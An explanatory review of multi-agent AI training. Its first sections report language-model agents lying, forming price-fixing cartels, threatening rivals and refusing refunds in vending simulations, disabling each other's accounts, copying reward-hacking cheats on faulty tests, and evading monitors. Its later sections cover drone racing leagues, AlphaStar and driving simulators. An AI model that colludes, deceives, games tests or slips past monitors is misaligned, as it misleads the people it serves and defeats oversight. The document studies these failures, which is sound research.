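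### How reward schemes shape language-model agents

AI companies have begun to train language-model agents to work together. The publicly known form is *subagent training*, in which a model learns to carry out parts of a task assigned by another model, the orchestrator. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects companies to move on to more complex joint training and describes what each way of rewarding the agents might encourage. Anderson argues mostly from incentives, with a few supporting observations.

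When agents share a reward, each does well by fitting in with the group. Anderson worries that an agent may learn to drop its own task for whatever the group is doing, which makes large-scale collusion easier. In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents meant to work separately began to communicate, and according to Anderson, the company believes that subagent training helped make them defer to one another. Limits on message length also encourage terse communication that people may find harder to read and monitor.

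A developer can instead reward each agent for its own contribution. That helps with the credit problem of a shared reward, but someone or something has to judge the contributions, and an agent can then gain by looking useful. Let $\hat{c}_i$ be the judged contribution of agent $i$ in a team of $n$, and suppose that the developer rewards each agent relative to its teammates:

$$r_i = \hat{c}_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \hat{c}_j$$

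These rewards add up to zero across the team, so agents that are supposed to cooperate have opposed interests. An agent can gain as much by spoiling or hiding a teammate's work as by doing its own work. Anderson expects free-riding, false claims of credit, and agents that obscure what they did so that others cannot take credit for it. Real reward schemes need not be purely relative, and any reward for the team's overall success would weaken the effect.

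Competition is expected to produce conflict, exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents. Anderson adds that training an agent to resist manipulation by others may also entrench its current goal, making the agent harder for people to correct.

Anderson doubts that using a second model to monitor for bad behaviour would solve any of these problems. If the behaviour still earns high reward, training favours versions of it that the monitor misses.

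Agents can also come into conflict without a competitive reward. Anthropic put three copies of a model on a shared system and told each to convert the same program into a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. The agents assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. In 120 runs per model, most with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic did not train the models in this experiment either, and the conflict in their goals came from the instructions.

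### Did competitive training make Claude form cartels?

Anderson's main example of competition comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation made by Andon Labs. In the solo version, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can trade and exchange messages. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds after Anthropic introduced training to resist adversarial agents. Anderson adds that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

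Anthropic's own *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 supports part of this. It reports that the model's predecessor, Opus 4.7, had training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, and that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8. But the passage concerns the solo version of the simulation and does not mention cartels.

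Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and that testers found none of the other deceptive or power-seeking conduct. When Opus 4.8 did turn down a chance to collude, it tended to cite the risk of punishment in its written reasoning, whereas Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had cited ethics. Andon Labs had also seen Opus 4.6 form cartels and falsely promise refunds before Opus 4.7 existed. Anthropic gives Opus 4.7 only as an example of a model with the training, so the published record does not establish when the behaviour began or whether this training started it.

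Removing the training lowered the model's final balance on the solo test. At the "Max" effort setting, Opus 4.8 ended the year with 2,992 dollars, compared with 10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the lower "High" setting, it ended with 5,787, compared with 7,971. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

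Collusion and deception have varied across later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026, reports that deceptive negotiation returned. Fable 5 was the only one of three models in the Arena to propose price-fixing, and in other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. In a later Arena contest covered by the trade publication Vending Times (2026), the models agreed on prices, but Opus 5 then broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi one. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, from September 2026, found no collusion among the three models, but all three deceived their suppliers.

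The simulations test finished models. The claim about training rests on Anthropic's statement about two models, which surely differed in more than their adversarial-agent training. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model identically except for the adversarial-agent training, then run both in the Arena.

### How cheating spreads between agents

*Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether language-model agents pick up this behaviour from one another. The experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, with each model session in each round counted as one agent.

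Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported the problem. Agents could cheat by, for example, writing code that returned the wrong answer that test required.

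Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of members' submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given this sentence, while team agents cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

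Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These teams wrote their own records, so agents with a problem that was easy to cheat on were also more likely to see a cheat. Vaid's experiments with planted records avoid this difficulty. In them, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of gpt-5.6-luna from 44% to 96%, of gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%, and of the older gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, and cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

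Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented later agents from cheating. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied their teammates' cheats. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which fits the large effect of changing only the label. The record also gives agents working code that passes a test every honest solution fails, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. If the second explanation is right, the numbers may not hold for tasks where honest work can also pass, because a teammate's cheat would be less useful there and might spread less.

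The habit of cheating lasted within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the baseline.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. How far a cheat spreads therefore depends heavily on the task.

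Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent sent a message naming the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one the system had accepted.

All of these agents had fixed weights, so the study is about deployment. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would cause lasting changes if they entered a training set. This is a concern because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts. If one agent in a hundred finds a cheat on its own, training has few examples to reinforce, but if its teammates can read and copy the cheat, most of the team's episodes may contain it.

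### When a team is less careful than its members

A group can also behave worse even when no member sets a bad example. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude agents with teams of the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars, discharging one cost 500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars.

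Nobody could meet both requirements, because catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the test set's 100 patients costs at least 1,445 dollars per patient on average. Each program therefore showed how its makers had traded safety against money.

In the teams, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other. Each condition ran about 30 times. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's program did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a model's gap on one task from its gap on the other.

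The researchers attribute this to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts and were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem if they did notice. In a statistical model of the sepsis runs, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams on average. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

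That analysis is suggestive, but it was open to bias. Another Claude model marked these behaviours in the transcripts, and it had access to the number of patients each program had missed. It had to quote evidence for every mark, which limits the bias but doesn't remove it. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The experiments on remedies give firmer support. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, raised the catch rate by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points. Apart from safety, *Worse Together* (2026) found that separate agents serving several users often performed worse than one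 coordinator, partly because requests never reached the right agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not train any models, and they tested only Claude models. Their finding that agents stay within their assigned roles fits Anderson's worry about subagent training, which rewards a model for doing its part and leaving the rest to the orchestrator. Testing that link would require comparing two versions of a model on the same task, one with subagent training and one without.

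### Social sanction gaming

In joint training, agents affect each other's returns, and returns determine what each agent learns. In November 2026, Khoriaty and Riché gave the name *social sanction gaming* to a hypothesised training failure in which agents help or hinder others' episodes and so influence which behaviour training reinforces.

Suppose agent A can do its task in two ways, $x$ and $y$, each worth a reward of 1, and uses both equally often. Training then favours neither. Now suppose agent B shares useful results whenever A uses $x$, which adds $h$ to A's reward, and gets in A's way whenever A uses $y$, which reduces A's reward by $h$. A's average return is still 1, but $x$ now returns $1 + h$ and $y$ returns $1 - h$. This gives $x$ an advantage of $+h$, so the learning algorithm strengthens it. B has in effect added a preference for $x$ that is not in the developer's reward function.

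If $x$ means reporting a faulty test and $y$ means exploiting it, B's influence is welcome. If the meanings are reversed, the group trains its honest members to cheat. This can happen without B intending it, because B may find some partners more useful to help. To do it deliberately, B would have to recognise that it is in training and care what A becomes, which is a much stronger assumption.

The extortion experiments of Weis and colleagues show that one agent's behaviour can affect how training changes another agent's weights. Their agents had two moves and 100 rounds in which to reward or punish each other. Language-model agents on a long task interact in messier conditions, and B's help may be too rare or too poorly timed to affect A's training much. Developers could measure the effect by training two copies of A, one with B and one with a partner that gives the same amount of help at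 random, and comparing how often each copy chooses $x$.

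## Choosing the partners a controller trains with

A developer can change what a controller learns without touching its reward function or its network, by changing which other agents are in the simulation. Training looks for the policy with the best average return over some distribution $\mu$ of partners:

$$\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i} \sim \mu}\big[J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})\big]$$

A kind of partner that never appears in $\mu$ has no effect on the result, and one that appears in one race in a thousand has very little. The usual training regimes differ mainly in whether $\mu$ contains no partners, other learners, the current policy, its past versions, or a mixed pool.

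### Training alone

Training without partners takes the fewest resources, because the environment behaves the same way throughout training and all of the agent's experience goes into the task itself. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone trained this way, which steers using one onboard camera and motion sensors. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, it beat three human world champions in head-to-head knockout races. It came third in the race for four autonomous drones, which Bahnam and colleagues attribute to its lack of collision avoidance. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025), which describes the drone that came second, reports that only two of the four finished, so the third-placed drone presumably crashed. In a second group of four, no drone finished. No team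 had a dedicated system for avoiding other drones, and Azhari and colleagues relied on differences in speed to keep the drones apart.

A drone can win duels without detecting its opponent, because the faster drone soon gets ahead and then has a clear track. Detecting other drones matters more in a crowded start. Geles and colleagues trained solo policies that receive no information about other drones. When four copies of such a policy start together, they follow the same racing line, and there is an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate.

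### Several learners at once

Independent learning makes the other drones visible and solid, and penalizes collisions with them. Each agent has its own network, so a four-drone run trains four networks. For each agent, $\mu$ contains only the few partners in the same run.

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two 32-gram drones against each other. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, and it lost 2 for a terminal crash. The drones learned to overtake and block without a specific reward for doing so. In one real race, the leading drone swung wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame.

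The better drone of the pair then raced policies trained in three other ways. In simulation it won 91% of races on average, but on one track its win rate fell to 62% and 66% against two of the rivals, often because they ran into it or flew erratically. In the real races, one rival flew so much worse than in simulation that it lost to every other opponent, yet all three of its races against the better drone ended in draws. The better drone crashed twice while it had a clear lead and once as both rushed for a gate at the start. Three races are very few, but they show why developers shouldn't choose training partners only for their skill, because a clumsy partner can lead a controller into situations that a good one never would.

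The independent learners that Geles and colleagues trained avoided each other almost perfectly but crashed into copies of themselves, again because these partners were unfamiliar. Drone 1 had trained with drones 2, 3 and 4, which had learned to leave its racing line free, but never with a copy of itself that took the same line.

### Current copies

Self-play deals with this by putting the agent's own policy into $\mu$. A drone that always keeps to one line now meets others that keep to it too, and all of them lose reward until the policy learns to give way. The opponent is also always at about the agent's level, which makes learning fast, and only one policy has to be trained. Self-play is now also a common way to train simulated drivers.

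*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that freezes one side while the other adapts to it, then swaps the roles. Because $\mu$ contains only one opponent at a time, the agent can overfit to that opponent, forget how to beat older versions, and cycle through strategies that beat one another in turn, as in rock-paper-scissors.

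### Past copies

*Fictitious self-play* keeps the older versions in play. The algorithm saves a frozen copy of the agent at regular intervals. Before each game, it draws one copy at random to be the opponent, and after the game it updates only the learning agent. When version $i$ is learning, each of the $i-1$ earlier versions has probability

$$P(j) = \frac{1}{i-1}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, i-1$$

The idea goes back to work by Brown in 1951, and Heinrich and colleagues adapted it for learning agents in 2015, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Freezing the opponent also lets developers use ordinary single-agent algorithms, because a frozen opponent is part of the environment for the length of a game, as *TStarBot-X* (2020) explains.

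In rock-paper-scissors, version 1 plays rock and version 2 learns paper, as in plain self-play. Version 3 faces a mixture of half rock and half paper, to which the best reply is again paper. Once the store holds one rock and two papers, paper and scissors are equally good replies. Each new version changes the mixture less than the one before, and it gradually approaches one third of each move.

In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture of all the stored versions converges to a Nash equilibrium. But developers normally deploy only the latest version, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the latest agent may still play scissors every time, and anyone who notices can beat it with rock. Drone racing and driving are not zero-sum, so the guarantee doesn't cover even the mixture there.

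Equal draws also waste time, because a strong agent beats most of its old versions almost every time. One remedy is to play mainly against the current copy. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Each past opponent $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and the algorithm lowered the score whenever the agent beat that opponent:

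$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of past opponents, $p_i$ is the chance of drawing opponent $i$, and $\eta$ is 0.01. Opponents drawn more often have more chances to lose, and dividing by $p_i$ compensates for this.

Another remedy, *prioritised fictitious self-play*, chooses opponents by how hard they are to beat. Let $x_B$ be the agent's estimated win rate against stored opponent $B$. The algorithm draws $B$ with probability

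$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

Suppose the agent beats three stored opponents 95%, 60% and 20% of the time. With $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the value used in the fighting-game benchmark *FootsiesGym* (2026), they play 13%, 36% and 51% of the games. An agent that loses constantly may learn little, so developers can instead use $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which favours opponents near the agent's level. The shares become 11%, 54% and 36%.

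Both rules measure difficulty by win rate, which can hide safety failures. If a drone beats an opponent in 95% of races and collides with it in the other 5%, the algorithm treats that opponent as nearly solved. A developer who cares about crashes could use the collision-free rate instead.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared these rules on a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They measured playing strength with an Elo rating, as in chess, and forgetting with the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

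| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past copies, drawn equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past copies, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current copies, half past copies (hardest first) | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against past copies alone prevented much of the forgetting but produced much weaker players. Mixing in current copies restored their strength without increasing forgetting.

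A controller's stored past copies all come from the same training run. If that run settled on driving on the left, storing a thousand copies adds no partner that drives on the right.

### AlphaStar's league

League training comes from AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that Vinyals and colleagues built at DeepMind. Past copies had not been enough to produce strong agents, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains, because every copy had trained to win against everyone. A human player who wants to improve may ask a friend to practise one awkward strategy against them, even if that strategy would lose to most people. AlphaStar's league included agents for this purpose:

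- Three main agents, one for each of the game's factions, trained to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all stored players, with priority for the hardest. The remaining 15% went to past main agents they could no longer beat and to old exploiters.
- Three main exploiters trained only against the main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the algorithm stored a frozen copy and restarted the exploiter from a network trained on human games.
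- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat every stored player. The algorithm restarted them a quarter of the time when it saved a copy.

Restarting the exploiters made them more likely to find different weaknesses. Priority sampling then made sure that the main agents played against the exploiters that had found them. The league eventually held almost 900 players, so if opponents had been drawn with equal probability, a main agent would have met any one exploiter in about one game in 900, and losing all of those games would barely have changed its average.

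In the simplified set-up, main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 284 points means an expected score of about 84% for the stronger player. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players on the game's official server.

Training took a lot of computation. Twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 specialised processors each, or about 46 processor-years. The league also depended on the variety of strategies in human play. Every agent started from a network trained on recorded human games, and the algorithm penalised it for straying too far from human play. DeepMind reports that the agents would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without this prior knowledge. Developers of a new kind of vehicle may have no such recordings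 to train on.

### A small league for racing drones

Geles and colleagues used a much simpler league, without exploiters. One drone learns at a time, and its opponents come from two pools.

With probability 75%, the algorithm draws opponents from the learning drone's own past. It saves a copy every 100 training iterations, which gives about 55 copies by the end. If $K$ copies exist, the chance of drawing the $k$-th oldest is

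$$P(k) = \frac{k^{0.9}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} j^{0.9}}$$

With 55 copies, the newest is drawn about 37 times as often as the oldest, and the newer half accounts for roughly three quarters of the draws. The older copies stay in use so that the drone doesn't forget how to deal with poor flying. How often a copy is drawn depends only on its age, so a copy that the drone keeps crashing into isn't drawn more often for that reason.

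In the remaining 25% of cases, opponents come from 20 fixed policies. Four are solo policies that fly as fast as possible and cannot detect other drones. The other sixteen are snapshots, from different stages of training, of four drones that trained together but learned independently. If the algorithm draws evenly from this pool, solo policies make up just 5% of all opponents. The 27 hours of training on one graphics card do not include the runs that produced these 20 policies.

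The training follows a staged curriculum. At first the opponents are invisible and the drone can fly through them, so it learns to fly fast before it has to avoid hitting them. Later they become visible and solid. The gates start at twice their real size and gradually shrink. The share of runs that begin at the starting line, rather than partway round the track, rises from 5% to 95%.

Drones also affect each other without touching, because each one pushes a jet of air downwards. Geles and colleagues added this *downwash* to the simulator. At every step, each rotor releases 96 simulated particles in a cone, and a drone that flies through them feels wind. The particles start at the speed

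$$v = \sqrt{\frac{T}{2\rho A}}$$

where $T$ is the thrust, $\rho$ the density of air and $A$ the area that the propellers sweep. For a drone of this size, that works out at about 7 metres per second in a hover and 18 at full thrust.

To test whether simulating downwash in training made a difference, the researchers flew two drones in circles of 3-metre radius, one 0.5 metres above the other, 15 times per condition. A lower drone trained with downwash held its height and sped up to get ahead of the disturbed air, while one trained without it struggled to hold a steady height and drifted behind. The target speed was only 2.5 metres per second, and the experiment did not measure crashes in races. But it shows that training partners need realistic physical effects as well as realistic behaviour.

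### Speed and crashes under each regime

For the main comparison, Geles and colleagues took four policies from each of five training methods. They drew 1,000 line-ups of four from this pool and ran each line-up 64 times from different starting positions, for 64,000 simulated races. In a separate test, each policy raced against identical copies of itself. Four of the methods differ only in their training partners:

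| Training partners | Average lap, mixed races | Race completion, mixed races | Race completion, four identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.93 s | Fails to finish most races | Very low |
| Three other learners | 5.02 s | Better than with no partners | About 60% |
| Own past copies | 5.06 s | About 80% | About 90% |
| Past copies plus 20 fixed policies | 4.96 s | Highest of all | About 90% |

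Most crashes were with other drones, and few were into gates or walls. League training produced safer and faster drones than independent learning or training against past copies alone, so these three regimes showed no trade-off between speed and safety. Only the solo policies were faster, by 0.03 seconds a lap. At race speed that is less than half a metre per lap, or about a metre and a half over a whole race.

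The solo policies still won the most races, because a lead of a metre and a half is enough to win, and a solo policy that survives the start flies the fastest line and never gives way. A developer who chose a controller by number of wins would therefore pick the kind that crashes most. The league-trained drone rarely came last and finished more often, so it would score better under any system that rewards finishing.

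The fifth method used the same league but a simpler network. Instead of the main network's attention encoder, which summarises any number of opponents in any order, it took a fixed list of opponents with zeros in the empty places. This network hit gates more often than it hit other drones. A varied set of partners therefore helps little if the network cannot process what it observes about them.

Geles and colleagues emphasise the crash rates from the test with identical copies. Averaged over groups of up to eight drones, the league-trained policy crashed 23.3% of the time and the solo policy 78.0%. This 70% reduction is larger than the 50% in the paper's summary, but the solo policy is a weak baseline because it can't detect other drones and its copies all head for the same point. Policies trained with past copies of themselves are a stronger baseline, and with four drones they did about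 as well as the league-trained policy. In this test, the league-trained policy did better only in larger groups, where its own completion rate also fell, to 56% with eight drones.

### How unfamiliar were the test opponents?

Geles and colleagues conclude that training with diverse opponents teaches a drone to fly safely among new ones. Their test pool was a weak check on this because most types of opponent in it resembled those the drone had trained with. The league had also included solo policies and independent learners, while the policies trained against past copies of themselves and the other league-trained policies resembled the drone's own earlier versions. Only the drones with the simpler network had no close counterpart in training, and they flew poorly, mostly hitting gates. The league and the test pool also each contain four solo policies, and Geles and colleagues do not state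 that these are different ones.

The results allow a rough check on how much familiarity with the opponents mattered. In races among four identical copies, with no solo policies or independent learners, training against past copies and training against the league work equally well, at about 90%. In mixed races, which include both of those other kinds of opponent, league training does better. This is what we would expect if the 20 fixed policies mainly taught the drone to handle opponents like them. But mixed races are also harder in general, so the league's advantage there might instead reflect a broader skill.

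The races with more than four drones are better evidence for the researchers' view. In those races the league-trained policy raced only against copies of itself, so familiarity with solo policies cannot directly explain its results. It still held up better than the policy trained on past copies alone, although neither regime had trained with that many drones. Perhaps practising against drones that never give way taught the league-trained policy to leave more room, which would help in any crowded race.

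### The champion and the motion-capture system

In the real races, the drones faced an opponent from outside the training pool, the Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper. Flying alone, he was nearly as fast as the drone. His best lap from a flying start took 5.19 seconds, and the drone's took 5.10. The gap widened when they raced each other. Against three drones, Schaepper completed 58% of the distance on average, not much more than in the duels. In one of those four-way races, two drones collided with each other, which let him finish second.

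Geles and colleagues suggest that people take more risks when they fall behind, whereas the policy keeps the same safety margin. Schaepper's account fits this. He said he fell behind at the start and then had to fly riskier lines to catch up. But he also found it hard to predict what a tight group of drones would do, and some of the difference may come from the drones having much better information. He saw the track through a forward-facing camera, while their 42-camera motion-capture system also tracked the competitors behind them, with up to 400 readings a second.

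Only the league-trained policy raced the human pilot, so the races can't show that a league makes a drone safer around people than another training regime would. Nine races are also too few to prove much about a crash rate.

The motion-capture system also limits where the results apply. During training, the researchers added noise to the measurements and sometimes hid opponents, so the policy does not depend on perfect data. But a drone with a single forward camera can lose sight of a neighbour for seconds at a time, and it would often miss a drone directly above, which is where downwash comes from. Geles and colleagues list vision-based flight as future work and acknowledge that a limited field of view would leave opponents only partly observable.

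### A fairer held-out test

The simplest improvement would be to hold out a whole kind of opponent. The researchers could train one league without solo policies and another without independent learners, then race each against the kind it had not trained with. Since the fixed policies are already trained, this would take two more runs of about 27 hours each. If the first league still races well against solo policies, training with varied opponents has taught it skills that carry over to new kinds. If it does no better against them than a drone trained only against its own past copies, the original result came mostly from familiarity with the opponents.

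Even this would test only drones from one laboratory, trained in one simulator with much the same reward, so the test pool should also include controllers that other people built in other ways. The drone that Azhari and colleagues raced would be a useful unfamiliar opponent because it follows a trajectory computed before the start and cannot react to other drones. The badly transferred policy that caused Pasumarti and colleagues' best drone to crash would be another. Slow drones belong in the pool too, because a league of fast policies gives little practice at overtaking something that is barely moving. Controllers from every training regime should face the same opponents from the same starting positions.

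AlphaStar is a partial precedent. Vinyals and colleagues tested their main agents against held-out opponents, each trained to follow a particular human strategy, and the main agents improved against them as training went on. The test was not fully separate from training, though, because the main agents had also learned from human games.

Drone competitions already provide many of the right conditions. The news agency Bernama reported that drones from different teams raced each other at a championship in Abu Dhabi in January 2026, each using a single forward-facing camera. No single team would control the opponents or the sensing there. A laboratory could enter both a league-trained drone and a solo-trained one in such races, and the organisers could record each drone's collisions as well as its finishing position.

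## Designing training scenarios for driving and other shared spaces

Besides the partners, the designer of a training scenario sets the map, the starting positions, the number of agents, the size and handling of each vehicle, what the controller can sense and what it is rewarded for. Designers often draw these settings at random for each run, a practice called *domain randomisation*. As with partners, a setting that never comes up in training has no influence on what the controller learns. Tests in the same simulator often use the same range of settings, so they miss the same conditions. For example, if every simulated road is dry, the tests provide no evidence about how the controller drives on ice, however many kilometres they cover.

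### How Gigaflow builds its traffic

Gigaflow is a driving simulator that researchers at Apple built for self-play on a very large scale. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used it to train a driving policy without any recorded human driving or scripted situations. Each simulated world comes together in five steps:

1. **Roads.** The simulator loads one of eight synthetic maps, which have 136 km of lanes between them. Stretching, shearing and mirroring the maps gives 128 variants.
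2. **Road users.** It places between 1 and 150 road users at random and gives each a destination and up to three waypoints. Their sizes range from a pedestrian to a vehicle 7 metres long.
3. **Control.** One neural network drives all of them, choosing every 0.3 seconds how to change speed and direction. For each road user, it receives the nearby road layout and traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of up to 20 others.
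4. **Driving style.** The simulator draws random weights for the terms of each driver's reward. The network receives the weights of the driver it is controlling, but not those of the drivers around it.
5. **Disturbances.** Up to 5% of drivers sometimes stop seeing other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Traffic lights have random timings, and some don't work.

The random reward weights produce the variety in driving. Reaching a waypoint adds 1 point. A collision at speed $v$ subtracts $\alpha_c + 0.1|v|$, with $\alpha_c$ drawn between 0 and 3, and running a red light subtracts $\alpha_r$, drawn between 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.999 per step, so waiting 10 seconds at a light reduces the value of everything after it by about 3%. A driver that expects 3 more points therefore loses about 0.1 by waiting. It will run the light if its $\alpha_r$ is below 0.1 and the junction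 is clear. Otherwise it will wait.

Waiting for a minute would lower the same driver's total reward by about 0.54, enough that roughly half of all drivers would run the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights to 10 seconds or less in training. They report that the policy still waits at the longer red lights in benchmarks.

Because the weights are hidden, a driver can't tell whether an approaching car will stop, so it has to leave room in case it doesn't. Gigaflow gets its variety by changing the settings of one policy, which takes much less compute than league training's store of different policies. But all the drivers still come from a single training run and may share conventions that no reward term controls.

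The full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. Late in such a run, nearly all driving is uneventful, so the algorithm discards about 80% of its samples and keeps those in which an action turned out noticeably better or worse than expected. This concentrates learning on the rare near-misses that a policy might otherwise lose the ability to handle.

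Each setting limits what results from the simulator can support:

| Setting | Gigaflow's range | What its simulated driving can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Variants of eight synthetic maps | Layouts and roadworks that the maps lack |
| Starting states | Random places on the road, no vehicles touching | Recovery from a crash already under way |
| Density | 1 to 150 road users | Heavier traffic |
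| Vehicles | Rigid boxes that all follow one steering model | Skids and jackknifing trailers |
| Sensing | A list of nearby road users, with some noise | A camera that misses a cyclist |
| Driving styles | Random weights on a fixed set of reward terms | Habits that no term describes, such as waving someone through |

The sensing limit applies to most of this research. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that all earlier self-play results in driving came from policies that received lists of objects and road features, and that its method is the first to train on camera-like images at large scale.

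### Three million kilometres between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then found that the trained policy drove an average of over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, before any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco.

The test was considerably easier than the training. All 50 cars were copies of the policy with cautious settings, including the highest collision penalty. The researchers removed the noise from the vehicles' movement, restored regular traffic lights and let the cars make decisions 15 times a second instead of about three. They also made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side, which gave every car an extra margin.

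In the earlier notation, the test measured $F(\pi, \pi, 50)$, the failure rate among copies, whereas the human figures come from roads shared with drunk, distracted and hurried drivers. The 3 million km do establish that Gigaflow can simulate traffic for a very long time without causing crashes, which is useful in a simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that all their work is in simulation and that claims about real roads would need further evidence.

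### Who decided which collisions counted

The policy beat the best previous results on three public benchmarks that include other drivers, without training on any of them. In CARLA, it drove routes with hand-designed hazards. In nuPlan and Waymax, it drove through short scenes rebuilt from recorded traffic, on real maps it had never seen.

The cars around it in nuPlan and Waymax follow versions of the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a formula for how hard a car accelerates:

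$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

On an empty road, a car accelerates at up to $a$ and eases off as its speed $v$ nears the desired speed $v_0$. It brakes when the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead falls below the safe gap $s^*$. The exponent $\delta$ is usually 4. The formula doesn't include vehicles to the side or what another driver is about to do.

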